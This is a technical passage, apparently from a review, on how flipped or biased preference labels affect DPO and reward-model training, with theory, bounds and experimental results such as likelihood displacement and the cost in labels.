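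Because pairwise training doesn't use absolute quality, it can also favour a poor response. In another of their examples, three responses score 9, 1 and 0, and the dataset contains two correctly labelled pairs, one in which the 9 beats the 0 and one in which the 1 beats the 0. Any model that never produces the 0 fits these labels perfectly, whether it gives the 9 every time, the 1 every time, or any mixture. If the reference model gave the 9 and the 1 equal probability, the two pairs would have equal effect, and the trained model would give each answer about half the time, for an average score of 5. The dataset would need a pair that compared the 9 with the 1 directly to show that the 9 is better.

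### When the chosen response loses probability too

Training can also make both responses less likely, because the margin depends only on the difference between the changes in their log-probabilities. With β at 0.1, the margin reaches 2 if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 30. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected response has almost no probability, whatever happens to the chosen one. For example, the loss is lower when the chosen response falls to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.001 than when the chosen response rises to 0.9 and the rejected one falls to 0.05, even though the first outcome leaves about 80% of the probability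 on other responses. This is because a hundredfold fall in the rejected response's probability lowers the loss more than a doubling of the chosen response's probability does.

In a related result, *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) analyzes the gradients and finds that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones.

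The loss permits such an outcome, but these arguments don't prove that training will produce it. If a model stored a separate adjustable score for every response, a small DPO step on one pair would always raise the probability of the chosen response. But a real language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so lowering the probability of one response also affects the probabilities of similar ones.

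In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the probability of chosen responses "likelihood displacement" and attribute it to this sharing. They trained small and medium-sized models on a single prompt, which asked for a one-word answer agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the probability of the chosen word during training, averaged over ten runs.

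| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Probability of the chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to harmless variants, such as "yes" without a capital letter. But when they had similar meanings, it often went to words with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more probable.

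This happens because the model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a DPO step moves the model's internal state along the difference between the chosen word's list and the rejected word's. Whatever "No" and "Never" have in common, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out of that difference. What remains can point towards words that are unrelated to "No" or mean the opposite. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states. The more similar the two responses are by this score, the more probability the chosen one tends to lose.

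Displacement can be serious in a realistic setting. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the fall. The one-word experiments gave similar results with IPO, so switching to IPO does not prevent displacement.

Displacement can occur without flipped labels, but it changes the effect of a flip. When the two responses are similar, a flip may lower the probability of both instead of moving probability from the better response to the worse one. The model may then drift towards answers that no annotator has compared with either.

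This drift is especially harmful in tasks with few correct answers. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems, along with pairs from UltraFeedback. They had checked the solutions against known answers, so flipped labels should have been rare in that part of the data. DPO made the chosen responses less probable than they had been under the reference model. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over twelve tests fell from 46.5 to 44.5, and its score on LeetCode programming problems fell from 20.0 to 8.3. Its scores improved on two tests that let it correct itself over several turns. The 70-billion-parameter run failed altogether because the log-probabilities fell without limit.

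Two other preference losses, KTO and NCA, kept raising the probability of the chosen responses and brought the smaller model's average to 48.8 and 48.1, respectively. Yuan and colleagues suggest that relative preferences are enough in ordinary conversation, where many answers are acceptable. A mathematics problem has far more wrong solutions than right ones, so when training makes a correct solution less probable, the lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one. They offer this as a hypothesis, and three training methods are too few to settle it.

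A common remedy is to add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. This directly raises the chosen response's probability, but Cho, Oh and colleagues point out that the added term can dominate training. At common settings, it affects the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does, and its weight stays constant while the DPO term's weight shrinks.

On a flipped pair, the remedy backfires because the chosen response is the worse one and the model keeps imitating it at full strength. Nvidia used such a term with a small weight. To guard against this problem, it also used its reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen responses when no known answer was available.

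### Which half of a flipped pair does more harm

Training on a flipped pair makes two errors, lowering the probability of a good response and raising that of a worse one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on which error matters more. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of these responses. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback prompts. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

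| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Replacing the best chosen response with a low-ranked one lowered the score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with a high-ranked one lowered it by 2.9. In the second run, every rejected response was a good one, and the model still improved greatly on its starting point. Unlearning some good responses therefore seems to do only modest harm when the model can learn from an even better one.

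Raising the quality of the chosen response usually also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the chosen responses held fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4.

They also compared DPO with plain imitation of the best responses, using rejected responses that came from the model itself as it trained. The win rates were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for imitation, so most of what the model learned from DPO must have come from the chosen responses.

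This evidence suggests that most of the harm from a flip comes from training the model toward the worse response, rather than away from the good one. If so, a flip matters most when the worse response is very bad. On prompts from Open Assistant, another open dataset, training with low-ranked chosen responses reduced the model's score for following precise instructions from 74.3 to 66.5. With the best chosen responses, the score fell only to 72.3.

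This is still an inference, because in all these runs the chosen response was better than the rejected one.

Pan and colleagues also derive the response distribution that minimizes the DPO loss. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the probability of a response y is proportional to

p₀(y) × ( w(y) / l(y) )^(1/β)

where w(y) is how often y appears among the chosen responses and l(y) how often it appears among the rejected ones. A response, or a kind of response, that wins more often than it loses still gains probability, even if annotators sometimes reject it. One rejection is ruinous only for a response that never appears among the chosen ones. Unfortunately, that is the usual position of an individual text in a preference dataset.

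A companion result describes how training reaches that optimum. Training pushes a response up when it wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and down when it wins less often. With 10% flips, a response that should always win wins only 90% of its comparisons, so training starts to push it down once the model predicts a win rate above 90%, which is the same balance point at ln 9.

The theory implies that responses absent from the data keep their probability, but in experiments on displacement, Razin and colleagues saw "Yes" become more probable after training on "No" and "Never". The formulas describe an idealized model without shared parameters, and they predict the average effect of flipped labels better than they predict what happens to a single response.

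### Training through a reward model

When developers train a separate reward model first, a flipped pair gets the same kind of weight in that model's training as it does in DPO, but the error reaches the language model differently.

DPO trains the language model on the two responses in the pair, so the training step directly lowers the probability of the good one. Under reinforcement learning, the preference pairs are used only to train the reward model. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out, the size of the score matters at this stage, so two responses with nearly equal scores are treated nearly equally.

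A single flipped label can affect the language model only by changing the reward model's scores for responses the language model writes. The reward model has to score the responses in thousands of pairs consistently, so many correct labels on similar responses will usually outweigh the flipped one. The language model remains as likely to write the rejected response as before unless the reward model also gives low scores to responses like it.

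When two responses are close in quality and labels on similar pairs disagree, the reward model learns a small reward gap. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 makes the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's 2.7 times what it was in the reference model. The trained model can therefore still produce the worse response.

Azar and colleagues also attribute this robustness to reward models fitting their data imperfectly in practice. If every label looks certain, the rewards that fit best are infinite, just as in DPO. But developers restrain the reward model during training, so its scores stay finite, and with finite scores the drift penalty keeps every response possible. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. A reward model trained to fit every label perfectly would lack it too.

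SLiC-HF compares two ways of training a summarization model with the hinge loss. The first uses the human-labelled pairs directly. In the second, the model writes eight new summaries of each post, and another model, trained on the same human labels, ranks them to form new pairs. Training converged on the new pairs, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off when the model trained directly on the human-labelled pairs.

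The best version with direct training beat the human-written reference summaries in 82.9% of comparisons, against 86.2% for the version with ranked summaries. The ranking model also judged these comparisons, which favours the version it had helped to train. When the pairs came from a reward model that scored summaries one at a time, the win rate was 82.4%, no better than with direct training.

The ranking model agreed with only 73% of held-out human labels, so the new pairs still contained errors by the human standard. These errors differed from an annotator's slips because the model applied one learned standard to every pair, while a slip affects only one pair.

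A learned standard protects against isolated mistakes, but not against a consistent bias in the labels, such as a preference for longer responses. Reinforcement learning applies the biased score to every new response, including responses longer than any in the dataset. The drift penalty limits this effect by keeping the language model's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

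## What theory says about the size of the effect

Labels flipped at random make a learner underestimate how much better one response is than another, but more data can largely make up for this. Flips concentrated on one kind of response can reverse the learned order, and more data then makes the learner more certain of the wrong order. Both situations can have the same average flip rate, so a rate of 10% can be almost harmless or can cause errors that more data won't fix.

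### Random flips shrink the gap

Let p be the chance that an annotator prefers the better response, and suppose that an unrelated slip then reverses the label with probability ε. (Here ε counts only the slips, not the times when chance alone favoured the worse response.) The better response ends up as the chosen one if the annotator prefers it and doesn't slip, or prefers the other one and does. The chance of this is

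q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

For any ε below one half, if p is above one half, so is q. Enough labels on the same two responses will therefore always show which is better, but the estimated reward gap between them will be too small. With a true reward gap of 2, the better response should win 88% of the time. At a flip rate of 20%, it wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.99 in a Bradley-Terry model.

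| True gap | Apparent gap, 10% flips | Apparent gap, 20% flips | Apparent gap, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

Wrong labels multiply small gaps by about 1 − 2ε and shrink large gaps by a greater proportion. No apparent gap can exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is also where DPO training stops pushing clear-cut pairs apart.

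This uneven shrinkage can upset the order of responses that annotators never compare directly. Suppose A is truly 4 points better than C, and B is 3 points better than C. Annotators compare A with C directly, but B is connected to C only through two intermediate responses, in steps of one point each. With 20% flips, A appears to be 1.32 points above C, while B appears to be 3 × 0.57 = 1.71 points above it. A standard Bradley-Terry fit then ranks B above A, no matter how many labels it has. A learner that knows the flip rate can avoid this error by solving the formula for p. A later section covers training losses based on this idea.

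### The price in labels

A smaller apparent gap takes more labels to detect. In a close call, the better response wins with probability ½ + δ, where δ is small. Flipping each label at random with probability ε reduces this to ½ + (1 − 2ε)δ. The share of wins among n labels fluctuates by about 1/(2√n), so the advantage is detectable only when that fluctuation is well below (1 − 2ε)δ. The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)²δ²), which is 1/(1 − 2ε)² times the number needed without flips.

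The last column below uses this to give the number of labels needed for the majority to be right 97.5% of the time. It assumes a gap of 0.2, where the better response wins 55% of clean comparisons.

| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to clean data | Labels for a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 390 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 600 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1,070 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 2,420 |
| 40% | 25 | 9,670 |

For clear-cut pairs, flipped labels increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor, but the total is still small. At a gap of 2, the majority of three clean labels is right 96% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped, matching that accuracy takes thirteen labels.

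Nobody collects hundreds of labels for one pair. A learner pools labels from many pairs that share features, so a realistic bound has to take into account how many parameters it estimates. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved such a bound for a model that scores responses by a weighted sum of k fixed features, as if training adjusted only the last layer. With n labels, the error in the learned weights is at most of order

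1/(1 − 2ε) × √(k/n)

Keeping this error constant as ε rises requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same factor as for a single close pair. If the starting model's responses cover the features well, the same increase in labels also keeps constant the reward that the trained model loses through estimation error.

The bound applies to a loss that corrects for a known flip rate, so it isn't a guarantee for ordinary DPO. Its hidden constants are also large, because they depend on the slope of the logistic function at the largest gap the model can express, and that slope is close to zero for big gaps. Allowing gaps of up to 5, instead of only tiny ones, multiplies the number of labels the guarantee requires by about 1,400. For neural networks whose features change during training, the bound has another term that doesn't shrink with more data. The bound is more useful for showing how the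 number of labels needed grows with the flip rate than for planning the size of a dataset.

An upper bound leaves open whether a cleverer method could avoid the cost. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proved a lower bound in a setting where annotators randomize their answers to protect their privacy. One way to do this is to reverse each answer with a set probability, so that nobody can be sure what an annotator really thought. Expressed in terms of the flip rate, the squared error of any method is at least of order

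(k/n) × (1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²)

As ε approaches one half, this grows at the same rate as the square of the upper bound, so any method needs many more labels when the labels are very noisy. The lower bound is much weaker at moderate flip rates. At a flip rate of 20%, it rises by only 11%, while the upper bound implies 2.8 times as many labels. Neither result shows how much of that difference a better method could eliminate.

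### Why well-separated data tolerate flips

These bounds concern how accurately a learner estimates rewards. Often the learner only has to put two responses in the right order, which is easier when its representations of the cases it must distinguish are very different. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, made this precise for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and the hinge loss.

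In their setup, the language model turns each prompt into a list of k numbers, which they treat as a point on a sphere. The prompts form two clusters. In one, the right answer is a particular word, and in the other the right answer is a different word and the first one is wrong. Each label flips independently with probability ε. Training adjusts only the output layer and stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The theorem guarantees a low error rate on new prompts, with high probability, as long as

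ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + κ)/κ) × √(log n / n)

Here n is the number of labelled examples, κ measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre, and C is a constant. Below this threshold, the error rate is at most of order exp(−kκ²/(5(2 + κ))), which is close to zero when the clusters are tight and there are thousands of features.

As n grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. Rearranging the inequality shows that n has to grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as before. Loose clusters also require more data. Reducing κ from 2 to ⅛ multiplies the data needed to tolerate a given flip rate by about 70, ignoring the logarithm.

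The theorem's conditions are much stricter than those summarised above. The centres of the two clusters must lie more than about 157 degrees apart, almost on opposite sides of the sphere. Another condition ties the permitted angle to the size of the dataset, and both conditions can hold only with more than 26 billion examples. If Im and Li's measurements of Llama-3.1-8B share a scale, they imply an angle of roughly 8 degrees for the better separated of their two real datasets. The theorem therefore does not apply to data like theirs, and the evidence for its general pattern comes from the experiments.

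They first trained a small linear model on artificial clusters with 512 features, varying κ from ⅛ to 2, the number of examples from 200 to 2,000, and the flip rate from 0 to 50%. Accuracy stayed high over a wider range of flip rates when the clusters were tighter or the dataset was larger. Near a flip rate of 50%, it fell almost linearly towards chance. This follows because reversing every label reverses every prediction, so the error at a flip rate of 60% must mirror the error at 40%. All three losses gave similar results.

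They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama models on two sets of short statements, each testing for one behaviour. These sets contain few errors to begin with, so the researchers could control the flip rate. One set tested for willingness to make acausal trades, and the averages of the two groups within the set were 18.3 apart in the model's internal representation. The other tested for a desire to remove safety precautions, and the distance was only 5.1. Accuracy began its straight-line decline at a much lower flip rate on the safety set than on the acausal trade set.

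Separation also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated both sets better than the base version and was the most robust of the three models. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them worst and was the least robust. The three models also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't establish that separation caused the difference in robustness. The answers were only a few tokens long, so the experiment is weak evidence about pairs of long responses that differ in many ways at once.

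An imprecise reward model can still choose well if the best response is usually far better than its rivals. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bounded the true reward lost by always picking the response with the highest learned reward. Apart from constants, the bound is the squared error of the learned reward raised to a power. The power is ⅓ if nothing rules out near-ties between the best response and its rivals, and it approaches 1 as near-ties become rare. With a squared error of 0.001, the bound is of order 0.1 in the worst case and 0.001 in the best.

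### Errors that depend on content

All the flips so far were unrelated to the content of the responses. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip instead depends on that content and on how the two responses relate to each other, which fits the biases of real annotators better.

Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain a fluent response with a subtle false claim, and annotators reverse the correct label on 70% of these pairs and 5% of the others. The overall flip rate is 11.5%, which is mild by the earlier formulas. But on the pairs with false claims, a true gap of 2 gives the accurate response a 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.88 = 35% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of −0.63 in a Bradley-Terry model. The majority verdict on such a pair is right 35% of the time with one label, 17% with nine, and less than 0.1% with 101.

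The language model learns the reversed preference only if it can distinguish the misjudged pairs from the others. If it can't, it learns one rule for all the pairs, and that rule follows the correct labels. A more capable model may learn what the misjudged pairs have in common and reproduce the annotators' mistake more faithfully. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies from example to example, but this is safe to assume only if the variation is unrelated to content.

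A bias can reverse close calls even if no kind of pair has a flip rate above one half. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the two directions of error separate rates. Suppose annotators report a win for the shorter response as a win for the longer one 30% of the time, but make the opposite error only 5% of the time. If the shorter response should win with probability p, it is the chosen one with probability

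0.7p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.65p

This exceeds one half only when p is above 69%, so a shorter response that is better by less than 0.8 points will lose most of its comparisons.

In the worst case, flipping a minority of the labels makes the whole set consistent with a different standard. Luo and colleagues describe this case geometrically in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. Suppose, for example, that the more accurate response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, and annotators flip the labels on the other 20%. Every label then favours the longer response. Nothing in these labels indicates that the standard is accuracy rather than length, and no statistical test on them could reveal that a fifth are wrong.

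Their simulations measured the angle between the true preference direction and the direction found by ordinary logistic training, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. With all labels corrected, the angle was about 9 degrees. Random flips widened it to 22 degrees, and flips tied to an irrelevant feature widened it to 34. Correcting the loss for an overall flip rate brought the size of the learned weights closer to the truth but left both angles unchanged. Flips tied to a feature turn the learned weight vector away from the true direction. If the features are spread symmetrically, random flips shorten the vector without turning it, so their 22-degree angle should fall towards zero as the dataset grows.

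### Limited attention can reverse a ranking

Even labels that favour the better response in every pair can produce the wrong ranking. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the observation that annotators split evenly over two responses for different reasons. The responses may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to notice. To cover both cases, Xing replaces the Bradley-Terry reward gap with

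default + attention × true gap

The default stands for habits such as favouring the first response or a familiar format. Attention is a multiplier that can differ from pair to pair. When it is zero, the label carries no information about quality.

In Xing's example, three responses to one prompt have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The example has no default bias, and annotators compare each pair equally often. The table uses one of the scales at which Xing checked the result.

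| Pair | True gap | Attention | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right on every pair, and A beats both B and C, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. When every pair has the same number of labels, the fit ranks responses by the sum of their win percentages, which is 60 + 60 = 120 for A and 40 + 88 = 128 for B. B comes out ahead because C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. Comparing A with B one and a half times as often as the other pairs would restore the right order, so the ranking depends partly on which pairs the developers collect.

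*AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking policies (programs that choose actions), gives an example where a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the policy with the lower average score first with any amount of data, even though every individual comparison is correct. One policy scores 1 on 70% of its attempts and 0 on the rest, and the other averages 0.85 with little variation. The first policy wins about 70% of their comparisons, because each comparison records only which policy did better and not by how much.

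Low attention also makes labels less informative. Xing proves that when the attended gap is small, the number of labels needed to decide which of two responses is better grows as one over the square of attention. In that case, halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed, as does a random flip rate of 25%. For a true gap of 2 and an error rate of at most 5%, the bound gives a minimum of two labels at an attention of 1 and 82 at an attention of 0.1. Comparison data alone can't separate the true gap, attention and defaults, because many combinations of the three predict exactly the same labels. A developer would have to learn more about the annotators, for example by recording how long they took, or help them notice what they miss.

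Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena. If a single reward explains all the choices, the apparent gap between models A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Uneven attention usually breaks this rule. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, violations made up 4.2% of the variation in the gaps, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. Chance would produce an excess this large less than 1% of the time. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer probably takes more attention. But pooling votes across many users and prompts can produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention, and Xing doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

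The excess is also small, so a single reward describes these votes well. This is only limited reassurance, because a default that adds a fixed bonus to each response, such as one for concise answers, produces no violations at all. The Bradley-Terry model fits such labels perfectly and learns the true reward plus the bonus. It therefore ranks the worse response higher whenever that response's advantage in bonus exceeds the gap in quality that raters attend to.

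### The limit on finding flipped labels

Removing flipped labels would avoid the need for extra data, but Luo and colleagues' detection limit restricts how many a method can find. Even an observer who knows the true margin d misjudges whether a label was flipped with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), or 12% at a margin of 2, because an unflipped label can also favour the worse response.

That limit assumes even odds of a flip. When flips are rarer, calling every contradicted label flipped is still wrong 12% of the time at this margin. Trusting every label is better if 10% of labels are flipped, because it is then wrong only 10% of the time. If 20% are flipped, calling the contradicted labels flipped is better, because it reduces the errors from 20% to 12%. In general, a contradicted label is more likely to be flipped than to reflect a real preference for the weaker response only when the margin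 exceeds ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. This threshold is higher in cleaner datasets, rising from 1.4 at a flip rate of 20% to 2.2 at 10% and 2.9 at 5%.

Flips on clear-cut pairs are therefore the easiest to find, and they also affect the model most during training. Flips on close calls do less harm to the learned order but distort the estimated size of the gaps between responses. Luo and colleagues point out that clear-cut pairs show which response is better, but only close calls carry information about the scale of the rewards, through how often the worse response wins. If flips occur at the same rate ε everywhere, the clear-cut pairs reveal that rate, because even the best responses win only 1 − ε of the time. If flips fall mainly on close calls, they look like ordinary wins by the worse response, and a learner with one label per pair will underestimate how much the responses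 differ in quality.

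## How much wrong labels cost in experiments

As researchers deliberately flip more labels, language models trained with DPO get steadily worse, while reward models trained on equally noisy labels often keep most of their accuracy. Much of this difference arises because the experimenters measured different things.

### DPO with random flips

In 2026, Luo and colleagues directly tested the effect of wrong labels as a baseline for their own training loss. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model already trained on example conversations, on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels at random and repeated each run with three random seeds. Each trained model answered 2,000 prompts, and a reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. Both models had gone through their data twice, so a 50% win rate means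 the flips did no harm.

The win rate fell from 50.0% with no flipped labels to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.8 points, so the decline is much larger than the variation between runs.

The share of the training benefit lost to flipped labels depends on how the model did before DPO. Cho and colleagues, whose recipe and evaluation code Luo and colleagues reused, found that the starting model won 21.6% of comparisons with a model trained for one pass on the original labels. In the later experiment, the model trained for one pass won 37.8% of comparisons with the model trained for two. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, these results correspond to reward gaps of 1.29 and 0.50, so two passes of clean training gained about 1.79. On the same scale, the flips reduced the gain by 0.16, 0.34 and 0.64,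 or 9%, 19% and 36%. The share of the benefit lost is close to the flip rate. This is a rough estimate, since it combines runs from two papers and treats the judge's verdicts as if they came from a single reward scale.

Slower training would explain most of the loss. At the start of training, when the margins are near zero, the average push towards the better response is ½ − ε, so flips reduce it by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Luo and colleagues used a β of 0.01, which means the log-probabilities of the two responses have to move apart by 200 before the margin reaches 2. The margins therefore probably stayed small, and the factor applied for most of the run. With 30% flips, training would progress at 40% of its normal speed, and two passes would be equivalent to 0.8 of a clean pass.

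The table orders all eight of their DPO results by this equivalent amount of clean training. Every win rate compares against the same model, trained for two passes on the original labels.

| Passes | Flip rate | Equivalent clean passes | Win rate | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4% | 65.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 30.1% | 65.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5% | 65.3% |
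| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 37.8% | 64.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 41.7% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

In the table, the win rate rises smoothly with the equivalent amount, whatever mix of passes and flips produced it. Two passes with 30% flips did about as well as one pass with 10% flips, as the calculation predicts. On this test, random flips seem to have had mainly the same effect as shortening the training run.

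If that is right, a developer could recover some of the lost performance by training longer. The second pass helped at every flip rate, even though the model was seeing the same flipped labels again. It added 0.38 on the Bradley-Terry scale with 30% flips, compared with 0.50 on clean labels, and the smaller gain may be an early sign of memorization. Luo and colleagues stopped at two passes, so their results can't show when memorizing flipped labels starts to outweigh the benefit of more training. The clean baseline also had room to improve, since some losses that allow for wrong labels beat it on this test even with 30% flips.

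### The claim that ten points of noise cost thirty

Gao and colleagues studied the same question in 2024 with an older and smaller model, the 770-million-parameter T5-Large. They trained it on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in dialogues. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired these at random. Their gold reward model supplied the correct labels, and an artificial annotator corrupted a chosen share of them. After DPO with a β of 0.5, the researchers used the gold reward model to compare the trained model's answers with its answers before DPO. They repeated each experiment five to ten times.

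When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. At a flip rate of 45%, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse.

The paper's abstract reports only the steepest part of this curve, where a rise of ten percentage points in noise can lower the win rate by 30. In these experiments, a drop that steep occurred only above a flip rate of 40%, which is higher than most estimates of noise in real datasets, though readers often apply the figure to all noise levels. Going from 10% to 20% lowered the win rate by less than a third as much.

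Two effects make the curve steeper as the flip rate approaches 50%. First, the factor 1 − 2ε shrinks proportionally faster. It falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, as the flip rate goes from 10% to 20%, but between 40% and 50% it falls from 0.2 to zero, which removes all of the remaining signal. Second, the win rate is more sensitive to a model's lead when the lead is small. A model that leads the starting model by 3 on the Bradley-Terry scale wins 95% of the time, and if that lead shrinks by 1, its win rate drops only 7 points. For a model that leads by 1, the same reduction lowers the win rate by 23 points, from 73% to 50%.

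The second effect also explains why the newer results seem to show more harm at low flip rates. Luo and colleagues compared each model with one trained on clean labels, and small losses are easier to see when the two models are nearly equal. We can use the gaps estimated above to convert their results to the measure Gao and colleagues used.

| Flip rate | Win rate against clean-label DPO (measured) | Win rate against the starting model (estimated) |
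|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 86% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 84% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 81% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 76% |

Each ten-point increase in the flip rate lowers performance relative to the starting model by no more than about 5 points. Both experiments therefore suggest that wrong labels reduce performance moderately up to a flip rate of 30%, despite using different models, datasets and settings.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether stronger regularization would help. Raising β, which penalizes drift from the reference model more heavily, didn't reduce the harm, and on summaries it sometimes made results worse. Raising the dropout rate, which randomly disables more of the network during training, clearly made results worse. A larger β limits learning from correct pairs as well as flipped ones, so it cannot by itself improve the balance between them.

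Gao and colleagues tried removing doubtful pairs. They kept only those where the Bradley-Terry formula gave the better response at least an 80% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. This removed more than half of the data, but it still improved the results at every flip rate when the errors fell mainly on close calls. With random flips, the remaining pairs had the same flip rate as before and filtering didn't help. A 99% threshold left too little data. The researchers computed the gaps from the gold reward model, so these results show how much a perfect filter could achieve. A developer would have to estimate the gaps from a model trained on the noisy labels.

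### Reward models lose less accuracy

Experiments on reward models usually report preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues, LMSYS contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and SafeRLHF is about safety.

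| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |

The researchers conclude that performance is largely unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped. However, reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the models look slightly more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 95% of it would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, a loss of about a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% would mean an accuracy of about 55%, which leaves only about a quarter of that advantage. The weakest result in the table may therefore be close to failure, but most of the others are reassuring.

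Accuracy also holds up because it depends only weakly on the amount of data. By the formula in the previous section, randomly flipping 30% of the labels is equivalent to making the dataset about six times smaller, or halving it between two and three times. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from summarization that each doubling of the data adds 1.1% to accuracy, so the flips would lower accuracy by about 3%. Among their own datasets, SafeRLHF benefited most from additional data, gaining 2.4–4.7% per doubling. By the same calculation, the flips would lower accuracy there by 6–12%, and the models in fact lost 6–15% of their peak accuracy.

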